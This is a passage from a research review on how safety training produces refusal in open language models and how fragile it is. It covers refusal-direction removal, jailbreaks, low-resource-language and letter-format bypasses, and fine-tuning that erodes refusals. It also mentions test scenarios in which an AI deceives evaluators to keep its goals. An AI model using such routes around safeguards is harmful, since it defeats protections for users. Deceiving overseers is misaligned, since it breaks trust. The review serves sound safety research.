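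So if Meta pretrained Llama again on the same data and gave it the same safety training, somewhat different jailbreaks would probably work on it. This doesn't show that safety data matters less than pretraining, because the researchers compared separate pretraining runs but only reordered the same post-training examples. For one corpus, they did swap in other public safety data, and the gap between models that share a base and models that don't was again about 0.18. That shows the pattern doesn't depend on Tülu's data, but it doesn't show how much a model's weaknesses change when its safety data changes.

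The judge, WildGuard, also mislabelled some replies. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, and a correction based on an audit of its labels lowered that to about 28%. If WildGuard made the same mistakes on similar replies, models from one base would look more alike than they are. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 replies from four models by hand. The uncorrected correlation was still 0.156 higher between models with a shared base than between models with different bases, although the estimate is rough (0.036 to 0.294). The gap also appeared at 150 million and 300 million parameters, where it was slightly larger than at one billion. Nobody has run the comparison on larger models.

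### How often a model breaks

The pretraining corpus hardly affects which prompts a model fails to refuse, but it strongly affects how often the model fails to refuse overall. The corpus accounted for 49% of the variance between models in average non-refusal rate across all prompts, the base model within a corpus for 32%, and the post-training seed for the remaining 19%. These shares are uncertain, with a range of 12% to 70% for the corpus.

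A single model still gives a poor estimate of the average non-refusal rate for its corpus. Its own average typically differed from the corpus average by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as the corpora typically differed from one another. When the researchers compared two corpora using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23% of the time. Using three base models per corpus reduced the typical error to 2.0 points.

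Most comparisons of chat checkpoints, including those between Llama, Gemma and Qwen, rely on one pretraining run per model size because each developer releases only one. A difference of a few points between two such models could therefore come from chance in pretraining. Larger differences, such as the fall in refusal when researchers remove a refusal direction, are much too big to come from chance in pretraining.

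### The last one per cent of pretraining

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, varied only the end of pretraining. They made six copies of an Olmo 2 1B checkpoint that had trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on 500 million more tokens, about 1% of the earlier total, from a different kind of text. The six kinds were general web text, differently filtered web text, writing about values and AI governance, safety text, mathematics and synthetic educational material. The safety text described harmful scenarios and included unsafe drafts with critiques of them.

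All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included refusals, and the same DPO on pairs that rewarded helpfulness. After SFT, the copies scored within about one point of one another on refusal, instruction following and general ability, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer any of them.

DPO then weakened refusal in all the copies, much as fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened it in Llama and Qwen, but some copies lost more than others. The table shows how far refusal rates fell in the web and safety copies, in percentage points. The test used only the harmful requests from XSTest, which pairs them with harmless ones that sound similar.

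| Further training | Test | Web text last | Safety text last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| DPO | BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO | XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| DPO | Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| RL on arithmetic | Average | 16.9 | 6.1 |

In the RL experiment, the models learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies reached about 59% accuracy, so the safety copy didn't keep its refusals by learning less.

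When the safety text appeared in training mattered as much as whether it appeared. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. DPO lowered refusal by an average of 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 points when it came first. The copy trained on writing about values and governance had more explicit refusals in its training text than the safety copy but no consistent protection, so exposure to refusal phrases doesn't explain the result. Perhaps repeated examples of harm next to criticism of it make refusal easier to retain, but the experiment doesn't test that.

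Each kind of text had only one pretraining branch, and the three seeds per branch varied only the later stages. The 150-model study found that the particular base model has a sizeable effect on how often a model refuses, so chance could explain part of an eight-point gap. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the gap, because the six copies shared 99% of their pretraining. A repeat with Pythia 1B gave a difference in the same direction (25.3 points lost against 10.5), though the Pythia copies started with unequal refusal rates.

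The protection shrank as the 500 million tokens became a smaller part of pretraining, from 9.1 points after 49 billion earlier tokens to 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. Released models are closer to the last case. For example, the 1.1 billion tokens of Tülu 3 data in Olmo 3's midtraining equal about 0.02% of its pretraining, and only some were safety examples. If the same relationship holds for larger models, those examples probably did little to make Olmo 3's refusals last.

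Keeping more refusals didn't clearly make the model safer, either. A harm classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the safety and web copies' replies were, and the safety copy refused more harmless requests. The safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse without improving the model's judgement about when to refuse.

### Why refusal might depend on one direction

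Researchers can also keep the base model fixed and vary the safety training. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) began with the publicly released stages of Olmo 2 1B: the base, the SFT and DPO versions, and two versions after RL. For each stage, Labunets extracted a refusal direction using 60 harmful requests and measured how much refusal fell when that direction was removed.

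The Olmo 2 base rarely refused, and removing its refusal direction made almost no difference. All the later versions refused nearly every request. Removing the direction reduced refusals in the SFT version and reduced them much more after DPO, although the direction barely changed between those stages. The base result agrees with the weak precursor that Reblitz-Richardson found in the Olmo 3 base, but not with the Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 bases, whose refusals depended on a direction. Labunets tried only one way of extracting the direction, so the Olmo 2 base could still have another kind of refusal mechanism. The stages also differ in data and length of training, so the comparison can't show that DPO's method caused the larger effect.

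To explain why SFT would produce a single direction, Labunets looked at the first token of the refusals in the training data, where shallow safety alignment also concentrates the change. Suppose a training refusal starts with token r. At the model's last layer, SFT pushes the activation along

w(r) − Σ p(v) w(v)

where w(v) is the vector that the model uses to score token v, p(v) is the probability it currently gives that token, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If every refusal starts with "I", then w(r) is the same for every harmful request. As long as the second term doesn't vary too much, training pushes all the activations in nearly the same direction, whatever the request is about.

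Labunets used stable rank to measure how concentrated these pushes are. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly its rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one. It is 1 when all rows lie along one line and rises as they spread across more directions.

For the first tokens themselves, the calculation is simple. Make a matrix with one row per training refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary, and put a 1 in each row under the token that opens that refusal. The squared singular values of this matrix are the numbers of times that each opening occurs. Labunets proves as a lemma that

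stable rank = 1 / (share of the most common opening)

If six of ten refusals start with "I", three with "Sorry" and one with "As", the stable rank is (6 + 3 + 1)/6, or 1.67. This is one divided by the 60% share of the most common opening, so it would be the same if the other four refusals all started with "Sorry". With 16 equally common openings, the stable rank would be 16. In the test by Qi and colleagues, at least 96.1% of Llama 2 7B Chat's refusals started with "I". If its training data had the same share, the stable rank would be at most 1.04.

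The lemma covers only the first tokens in the data. The model's own predictions and its other layers also shape the activations, so 16 openings needn't produce 16 refusal directions. In Olmo 2, the refusal activations for 60 harmful requests had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3, as did the changes caused by a small training step. The average change from a step towards refusing aligned with the refusal direction, while a step towards random English words moved the activations the opposite way. This supports the idea that training steps towards refusing build the direction, although the match was only partial.

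### Varied openings and repeated removal

Labunets then tested whether more varied openings make refusal harder to remove. Starting from the finished Instruct model, Labunets trained separate copies to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings, and stopped training each copy once it refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and their refusal rate fell less when Labunets removed the direction. The largest fall at any point in training was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16.

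Doubling the number of openings therefore reduced the largest fall by about a third, but one direction still controlled many of the refusals. The experiment differed greatly from ordinary safety training because the model could already refuse and the questions were harmless. Labunets also extracted and tested the direction on the same questions. A better test would start from the base model and vary the openings across a full set of safety data.

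Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, deliberately trained models to refuse through several directions. They started from five released chat models with 2 billion to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B. In each of ten rounds, they found a direction that controlled refusal, removed it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests without them. The training also kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original's.

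After this training, removing all ten directions from Llama 3 8B raised its attack success rate from 0% to only 1%. Coalson and Hong also trained a version in which each round removed only the newest direction, so the model could go on using the older ones. That version also had several directions that could each cause refusal when added, but removing them all together raised its attack success rate from 0% to 97%. A model can therefore have many working refusal directions without any real backup, much as the studies of refusal cones suggested.

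The 1% is less surprising because the last round trained the model to refuse under exactly those conditions. Only the first five of the ten directions were noticeably active on harmful requests, and the activity of the other five was close to zero. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have taught the model to refuse in ways that no single direction captures.

The training also protected against jailbreaks, although it hadn't included any. Averaged over six kinds of jailbreak and all five models, the attack success rate was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other defences. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.6%. The effect on harmless requests varied between models. On 50 XSTest requests that sound harmful but aren't, the share answered fell from 98% to 92% for Llama 3 8B and from 72% to 46% for Llama 2 7B.

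These results show that chat models don't have to depend on one direction. Standard safety training seems to produce this dependence when nothing in the data or the objective rewards a backup. Both experiments started from chat checkpoints, so they don't show whether a developer could get the same result by training a base model this way from the start.

### Removing knowledge before training ends

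Safety training usually leaves a model's knowledge of harmful subjects in place, so a short round of fine-tuning can bring harmful answers back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that knowledge out from the start. They pretrained several 6.9B models on 550 billion tokens, using the full data for some and removing documents related to biological threats for others. The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents, including many harmless ones, because the researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little.

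The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to dangerous knowledge but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that gave the model one answer at a time to score. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects were about the same as the unfiltered model's.

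O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on a chosen subject. They fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary encyclopaedia text. The circuit-broken models soon recovered the suppressed knowledge, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of training on text about the missing subject, over ten times as many as earlier post-training defences had.

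This is probably because fine-tuning can quickly restore what a model has learned to suppress, but has to teach missing knowledge almost from scratch. However, the filtered models could still use the answer when the researchers put a passage containing it in the prompt. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two methods worked well together, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage at once.

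None of these models had instruction training, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about refusal. Filtering also works for only some harms. A model needs specialist facts to help with a biological weapon, but it can write an abusive message using ordinary language, and no filter could remove that ability without ruining the model.

### Adding examples of good behaviour

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as a baseline, but studied behaviour instead of knowledge. They tested whether a model learns how an AI assistant acts from the descriptions of AI in its pretraining data. They trained three more 6.9B models, one on data with most discussion of AI removed and two with synthetic documents added, making up about 1% of the data. The documents described AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one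 set and well in the other.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. A typical misaligned option was deceiving evaluators to preserve the AI's own goals. The researchers had written synthetic documents to match some of the questions and held out the rest. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
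| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. The trained model also improved on held-back questions, so it hadn't simply memorised answers. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so they don't test how the trained model would behave in a long conversation or when using tools.

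Tice and colleagues then gave all four models identical SFT and DPO, with about 150,000 safety examples in the SFT data. The models still differed after this training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that earlier exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train out of a model.

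The comparison also shows that the choice of safety data matters. The public data taught models to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, but the test was about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. The researchers think this mismatch explains why the model with good examples became slightly worse during post-training. A developer whose safety data covered deception might find a much smaller gap between the two models.

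Good examples also helped when they were added only in the last 1% of base training, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. The misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the examples were present throughout. The late text made up only about 0.1% of all the pretraining data, a proportion at which Lu and colleagues found a small and uncertain effect on refusal. The two results may differ because these documents matched the later test much more closely than general safety text matches a list of harmful requests.

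Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, at about 20,000 GPU-hours each, and their error bars cover only changes in prompt wording. The fall from 45% to 9% is probably too large to be chance, but the rise from 45% to 51% could easily be chance. The benefits of the good examples lasted through further harmless training, but the examples didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations.

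## How far the findings extend to other models

The models behind the three best-known findings have at most 72 billion parameters, use all their weights for every token and start answering immediately. Researchers tested them mostly in English, with requests for free-form replies. Many newer models reason at length before answering, use only part of their weights for each token, and accept images as well as text. Recent studies test some of these differences, usually on small open models.

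### Safety with and without reasoning

A reasoning model writes a trace, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before it answers. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested 12 of the Olmo 3 7B checkpoints on two lists of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Each checkpoint answered each request once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer gave real help with the harmful task.

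| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench: harmful | AILuminate: harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Think gave more harmful answers than Instruct at both stages. That doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference, because the two versions had different training data and objectives. Instruct also went through Think's SFT and then an extra round of its own, which cut the harmfulness rate by about two-thirds.

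DPO raised the harmfulness rate in both versions. Olmo's developers had reported that Think became safer at every step on their own benchmark, so whether a training stage seems to help can depend on the test. The audit also covered models trained by RL straight from the base. On SORRY-Bench, the base had a harmfulness rate of 39.0%, compared with 10.3% for the RL model trained to follow exact instructions and 55.7% for the one trained on general chat. Training for something other than safety can evidently change this rate a lot in either direction, though a low rate may partly reflect poor answers rather than refusals.

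Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because users can switch its reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Turning reasoning on raised the share of harmful final answers from 47.1% to 52.8% at 0.6 billion parameters, from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion, from 16.4% to 18.9% at 4 billion and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion. The last increase narrowly missed statistical significance. When Latif and colleagues also counted harmful content in the reasoning trace, the increases were 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points, partly because the trace gives the model a second place to produce such content. The harmfulness rate to compare with the base model therefore depends on whether reasoning is on and whether the trace is counted.

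### Where a reasoning model loses its refusal

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier to predict refusal from last-layer activations, then applied it at every token of the reasoning trace. In reasoning models that did badly on safety tests, the refusal score rose, stayed high for most of the trace and fell sharply over the last few tokens, where a fixed template closes the reasoning. Two better-aligned families, Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

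The classifier may detect more than an intention to refuse, because its refusal examples came from harmful requests in AdvBench and its non-refusal examples came from ordinary conversations. A high score midway through a trace could therefore mean that the model is discussing a crime rather than about to decline. In a second, more persuasive experiment, Yin and colleagues identified attention heads that lowered the refusal score at the end of the trace. Switching off a small set of these heads reduced the attack success rate to below 10%.

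In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the drop at the start of the trace instead. They studied three models that DeepSeek had made by training Llama and Qwen models on the output of its large reasoning model, R1. They compared these with Instruct models from the same families and took the refusal vectors from the Instruct models. While processing a harmful request, the reasoning models partly matched the Instruct models along these vectors, but their refusal signal dropped at the first generated token.

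Yin and colleagues tested the same three distilled models, so the disagreement must come from the methods. Nearly all the distilled models' traces open with "Okay" or "Alright", even those that end in a refusal. An Instruct model about to write "I cannot" should differ at that point from a model about to write "Okay", regardless of whether either eventually refuses. The drop at the first token may therefore mostly reflect the opening word.

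The opening of the trace does affect the outcome, though. When Yang, Yu and colleagues started the trace with a single safety-related token, the attack success rate fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model. Some of this improvement probably came from a general shift towards refusing, since a longer safety phrase at the start raised the 8B model's score for mistaken refusals from 5.2% to 22.4%.

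*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) directly tested how much the reasoning trace determines whether a model complies. The researchers gave 1,946 prompts to four reasoning models, generated five traces per prompt and sampled five answers from each trace. If every answer after one trace scores 0 for compliance and every answer after another scores 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers but zero within each trace, which means the trace determines the outcome. In all four models, fixing the trace substantially reduced the variation in compliance.

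To find out when the outcome becomes fixed, the team took 32 prompts per model whose outcomes varied between traces. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B model, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one prompt, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0 and 0.98. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the outcome became fixed gradually over the trace. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to reason about its safety policies, while DeepSeek documents no dedicated safety training for the distilled models.

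The few-token account therefore works for the distilled Llama if the tokens that matter are the first ones in the reasoning trace instead of the first ones in the answer. It fits GPT-OSS much less well. These studies measure where refusal is decided, not where safety training changed the output. Measuring where the output changed would require comparing a reasoning model with its base, token by token, on harmful requests.

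The single-direction account of refusal also fits these models less well. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal direction, harmful compliance rose in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Scores on harmless reasoning tasks typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value, whereas chat models had lost at most a point or two on general knowledge and school maths. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) conclude from a distilled Llama model that refusal depends on both the activations and the written reasoning, since changing the activations had its full effect only when the model could also rewrite its reasoning.

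Their baseline is hard to reconcile with other measurements. They report that the distilled Llama refused all 100 JailbreakBench requests, while Yang, Yu and colleagues report a 45% attack success rate for the same model on the same benchmark, before any intervention. Differences in sampling and scoring may explain part of this gap, but it is so large that small differences between studies of this model mean very little.

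### Languages

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) paired each of 385 harmful requests from AdvBench with a harmless request of the same structure and produced versions in 18 languages. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for multilingual use. With plain translations, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in the languages with the most training data, such as English, Spanish and Chinese, and over 70% in the two groups of languages with the least. For the lowest group, which includes Yoruba and Zulu, the average failure rate was close to 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen and about 35% for Aya.

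These figures overstate how much harmful help the models gave. The researchers translated each reply into English and counted the attack as successful unless a classifier labelled the reply a refusal. Their filter for incoherent replies checked only that a reply was in a plausible language, used valid characters and was at least 20 characters long. A model that misunderstood a Yoruba request and wrote something irrelevant would count as having complied.

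The team also trained a classifier for each language to tell harmful from harmless requests using the model's activations. The classifiers worked well in all but the lowest-resource languages, even where the models often failed to refuse. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the models often represent harmful requests as harmful, but too weakly along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. However, the paired requests differ mainly in the words that make one of them harmful, so a classifier trained on Swahili pairs could succeed by learning those words, even if the model doesn't represent them as harmful.

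If the researchers' reading is right, the single direction would still control refusal in other languages, but the finding would be less useful in practice because many harmful requests would fail to activate that direction. Earlier work they cite is consistent with this reading, having found that a refusal direction transfers between languages covered by safety training.

### Images and multiple-choice questions

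A model may need to refuse a harmless question about an image because the image does not contain the answer. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested three vision-language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on such questions. Telling the models to refuse when the evidence was insufficient, or simply when a question should not be answered, raised refusal by 18 to 45 percentage points. Telling them to refuse only harmful requests changed refusal by between −2 and +13 points.

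Further post-training made the models refuse more often than adding an activation direction did, but it also made them sometimes refuse and then attempt an answer anyway. The direction, computed from questions the model had refused and ones it had answered, worked across different prompts and did not make the models refuse answerable questions. The difference-of-means method therefore carries over to image models. But none of the questions was harmful, so the experiment did not test whether safety refusals in these models depend on one direction.

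Changing the answer format can stop a model from refusing, even when the subject stays the same. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each model received every question twice, once in its original form with an instruction to reply with one letter, and once as an open question. In the letter format, the models almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused in open form. Llama refused about 10% of the open questions and Qwen only about 1%, so the evidence from Qwen rests on few refusals.

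For questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the cosine similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12. In the letter format it fell to about 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. The instruction to give only a letter caused most of the change, cutting the probability of the token that opens Llama's refusals from about 0.5 to 0.05. Qwen's activations showed a similar but much weaker pattern.

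The few-token account predicts roughly this result. If a model refuses by starting its reply with "I cannot", it can't refuse that way when it follows an instruction to begin with an answer letter. Choosing the right letter also helps a user much less than a written explanation would, so the low refusal rate may be partly reasonable. Epifantsev and colleagues argue that scores on such tests mainly measure what a model knows and are weak evidence of whether it would refuse an open question.

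### Families, size and architecture

The 13-model result covered several model families, but removing the refusal direction affects them differently. Reblitz-Richardson found that removing it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, but Olmo 3 7B's only from 75% to 73%. In some families, the direction may carry more information about things other than refusal.

In Olmo 3, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, activations varied along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions at the token where the model is about to reply. In the first three models, they varied along more than 33 at ordinary words. The small number of dimensions just before the reply might help explain why one direction can have so much influence in otherwise different models.

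The best layer and position for finding a refusal direction vary even among models built the same way. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* includes a test of 12 small models that differ only in their pretraining run and post-training seed. Removing a refusal direction at each model's own best layer and position doubled its failures on plainly harmful requests. But no single combination of layer and position met the selection criteria in more than five of the 12 models.

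Many of the largest open models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer has many MLPs, called experts, instead of one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) found that one direction could suppress most refusals in all three models tested, OLMoE, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 20B. A single expert's output carried much of the signal, but the experts that the router favoured for harmful requests were not reliably the ones that carried it.

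*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) also found the safety-relevant signal spread across many experts. Most of Mixtral's experts handled both benign and harmful prompts, and in one test, switching off five experts reduced refusals only from 24 to 14 per 100 prompts. Refusal in these models is therefore easier to control through the residual stream, which collects every expert's output, than through a few experts.

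Marbut and colleagues weakened GPT-OSS's refusals by subtracting a fixed vector, and Yamaguchi and colleagues did so by directional ablation, so a single direction at least partly controls refusal in this model. But GPT-OSS is also a reasoning model, and text inserted into its reasoning trace can change whether it refuses. In Reblitz-Richardson's tests, inserted reasoning made it refuse all seven harmless requests and comply with six of ten harmful ones. If a direction controls refusal less reliably in GPT-OSS than in an ordinary chat model, the cause could be either the architecture or the reasoning.

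Almost no published studies test the three findings on open mixture-of-experts models above 100 billion parameters. Mixtral, the largest model in the studies above, has about 47 billion. DeepSeek has released both base and chat weights for V4, which makes a much larger comparison possible but expensive. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters. At eight bits each, they take up about 1.6 terabytes, which would fill twenty 80-gigabyte GPUs and leave no memory for running the model.

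### Modified models on public hubs

Anyone can modify an open model and publish the result, so the models people download may differ from the developer's chat checkpoint. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) tested whether activations alone could reveal a loss of safety. It used 14 checkpoints from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Seven were developers' instruction-tuned models, two were base models and five were versions other people had modified to refuse less.

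For each model, Messenger took 16 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, computed their difference of means and measured how far apart the two groups were along it:

separation = (harmful mean − harmless mean) / pooled standard deviation

If the group means are 9 and 1 and the pooled standard deviation is 2, the separation is 4. Messenger then measured how often each model complied with 20 harmful requests from JailbreakBench.

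| Type of checkpoint | Separation | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six of the seven instruction-tuned models | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5% to 57% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1.4 | 95% |
| Two base models | 0.5 and 0.7 | 88% and 75% |
| Two fine-tunes with refusals filtered from the data | 1.3 and 1.4 | 95% and 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal direction removed | 3.3 | 93% |
| A similarly modified Gemma 2 9B | 4.5 | 100% |
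| A Llama 3.1 8B fine-tune that rarely refuses | 5.5 | 97% |

Across all 14 models, the correlation between separation and compliance was −0.546, so separation accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance. The correlation between the two rankings was weaker (−0.423) and not statistically significant. The measurements are also rough. Because there are only 16 pairs but thousands of dimensions, the direction partly fits the particular requests, which inflates the separation. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored 8.4, above its 95% interval of 3.6 to 8.0.

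The compliance figures have problems too. Messenger detected refusals by matching phrases in the first 250 characters, so a base model's rambling could count as compliance. The unmodified Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 57% compliance, yet it refused 98% of AdvBench requests when Du and colleagues tested it. The two tests used different requests, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The modified Gemma and the last Llama fine-tune are the most informative cases. They complied almost every time, even though their activations still separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as the originals' did. This makes sense if the measure mostly reflects recognition of harm, since a model can still recognize harm after it stops refusing. The low scores for base models are harder to interpret. Messenger concludes that models without safety training never learn to separate harmful from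 harmless content, but Kazemi and colleagues found units in Qwen3 base checkpoints that largely separated the two. A weak difference at the last token of the prompt doesn't rule out a stronger one elsewhere in the network.

Surveys of public hubs have concentrated on models whose safety behavior people changed on purpose. Messenger cites one by Sokhansanj, which counted 8,608 repositories of such models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The modified models complied with 74% to 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals. Those figures don't measure how much safety a model loses when it is fine-tuned for an ordinary purpose, such as customer service.

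VibeThinker 3B, which its developers built from Qwen2.5 3B to improve reasoning, is one released example of training for another purpose. On 200 harmful requests, Latif and colleagues judged 16.6% of its final answers unsafe, compared with 12.3% for the Qwen model. Further training on 30 prompts, half of them harmful, lowered VibeThinker's rate to 10.4%, while its accuracy on a maths test fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%. The original gap between the two models may come partly from VibeThinker reasoning before it answers, so it is only suggestive evidence that harmless fine-tuning eroded safety.

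### Closed models

Developers of closed models don't publish weights, so outsiders can't compare base and chat checkpoints, read activations or remove a direction. They also can't study the full reasoning because, as Yang, Meier and colleagues point out, proprietary models don't show it in unaltered form.

Outsiders can still measure how closed models behave. Latif and colleagues found that three commercial models gave harmful answers to 2.5% to 4.3% of AILuminate requests, compared with 10.8% to 21.8% for three small open models without reasoning. But companies may also use separate filters to block requests or replies, and may monitor accounts for misuse. A low rate of harmful answers could come from any of these safeguards, so it does not show that the model's own refusals are robust. The safeguards could also make a closed model with fragile refusals hard to misuse.

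The finding about fine-tuning has the most direct support, since GPT-3.5 Turbo also refused less often after fine-tuning on harmless data through OpenAI's service. That model dates from 2023, and a company that runs such a service can screen the training data or test the fine-tuned model before a customer uses it.

For the other two findings, GPT-OSS is among the closest available substitutes for closed models. OpenAI trained it with RL methods similar to those it used for its closed o3 model. If closed reasoning models resemble GPT-OSS, whether they refuse is probably determined over the course of the reasoning trace, and a single direction may have less control over refusal than it does in Llama 2. This is a long extrapolation from a model with 20 billion parameters.

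### The three findings compared

In the table, "supported" means that the finding held in the available tests, even if there were few. "Mixed" means that results conflict or only part of the finding held.

The single-direction entries concern refusals of harmful requests, because Joad and colleagues found that other kinds of refusal survive the removal of a safety direction. The size entry for the first-few-tokens finding refers to measurements on harmful answers. Tests on models of up to 70 billion parameters mostly compared the checkpoints on other tasks. The language entry for harmless fine-tuning rests on earlier work, cited by Ifebi and colleagues, which found that harmless training data in low-resource languages was enough to undermine refusal.

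| Finding | Model family | Size | Reasoning models | Other languages | Closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One direction controls refusal | Supported | Supported up to 72B, untested above 100B | Mixed | Mixed | Untested |
| Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens | Supported | Supported around 7B, untested above 100B | Mixed | Untested | Untested |
| Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal | Supported, but the size of the loss varies | Supported up to 8B, untested above 100B | Mixed | Supported by limited evidence | Supported for GPT-3.5 Turbo only |
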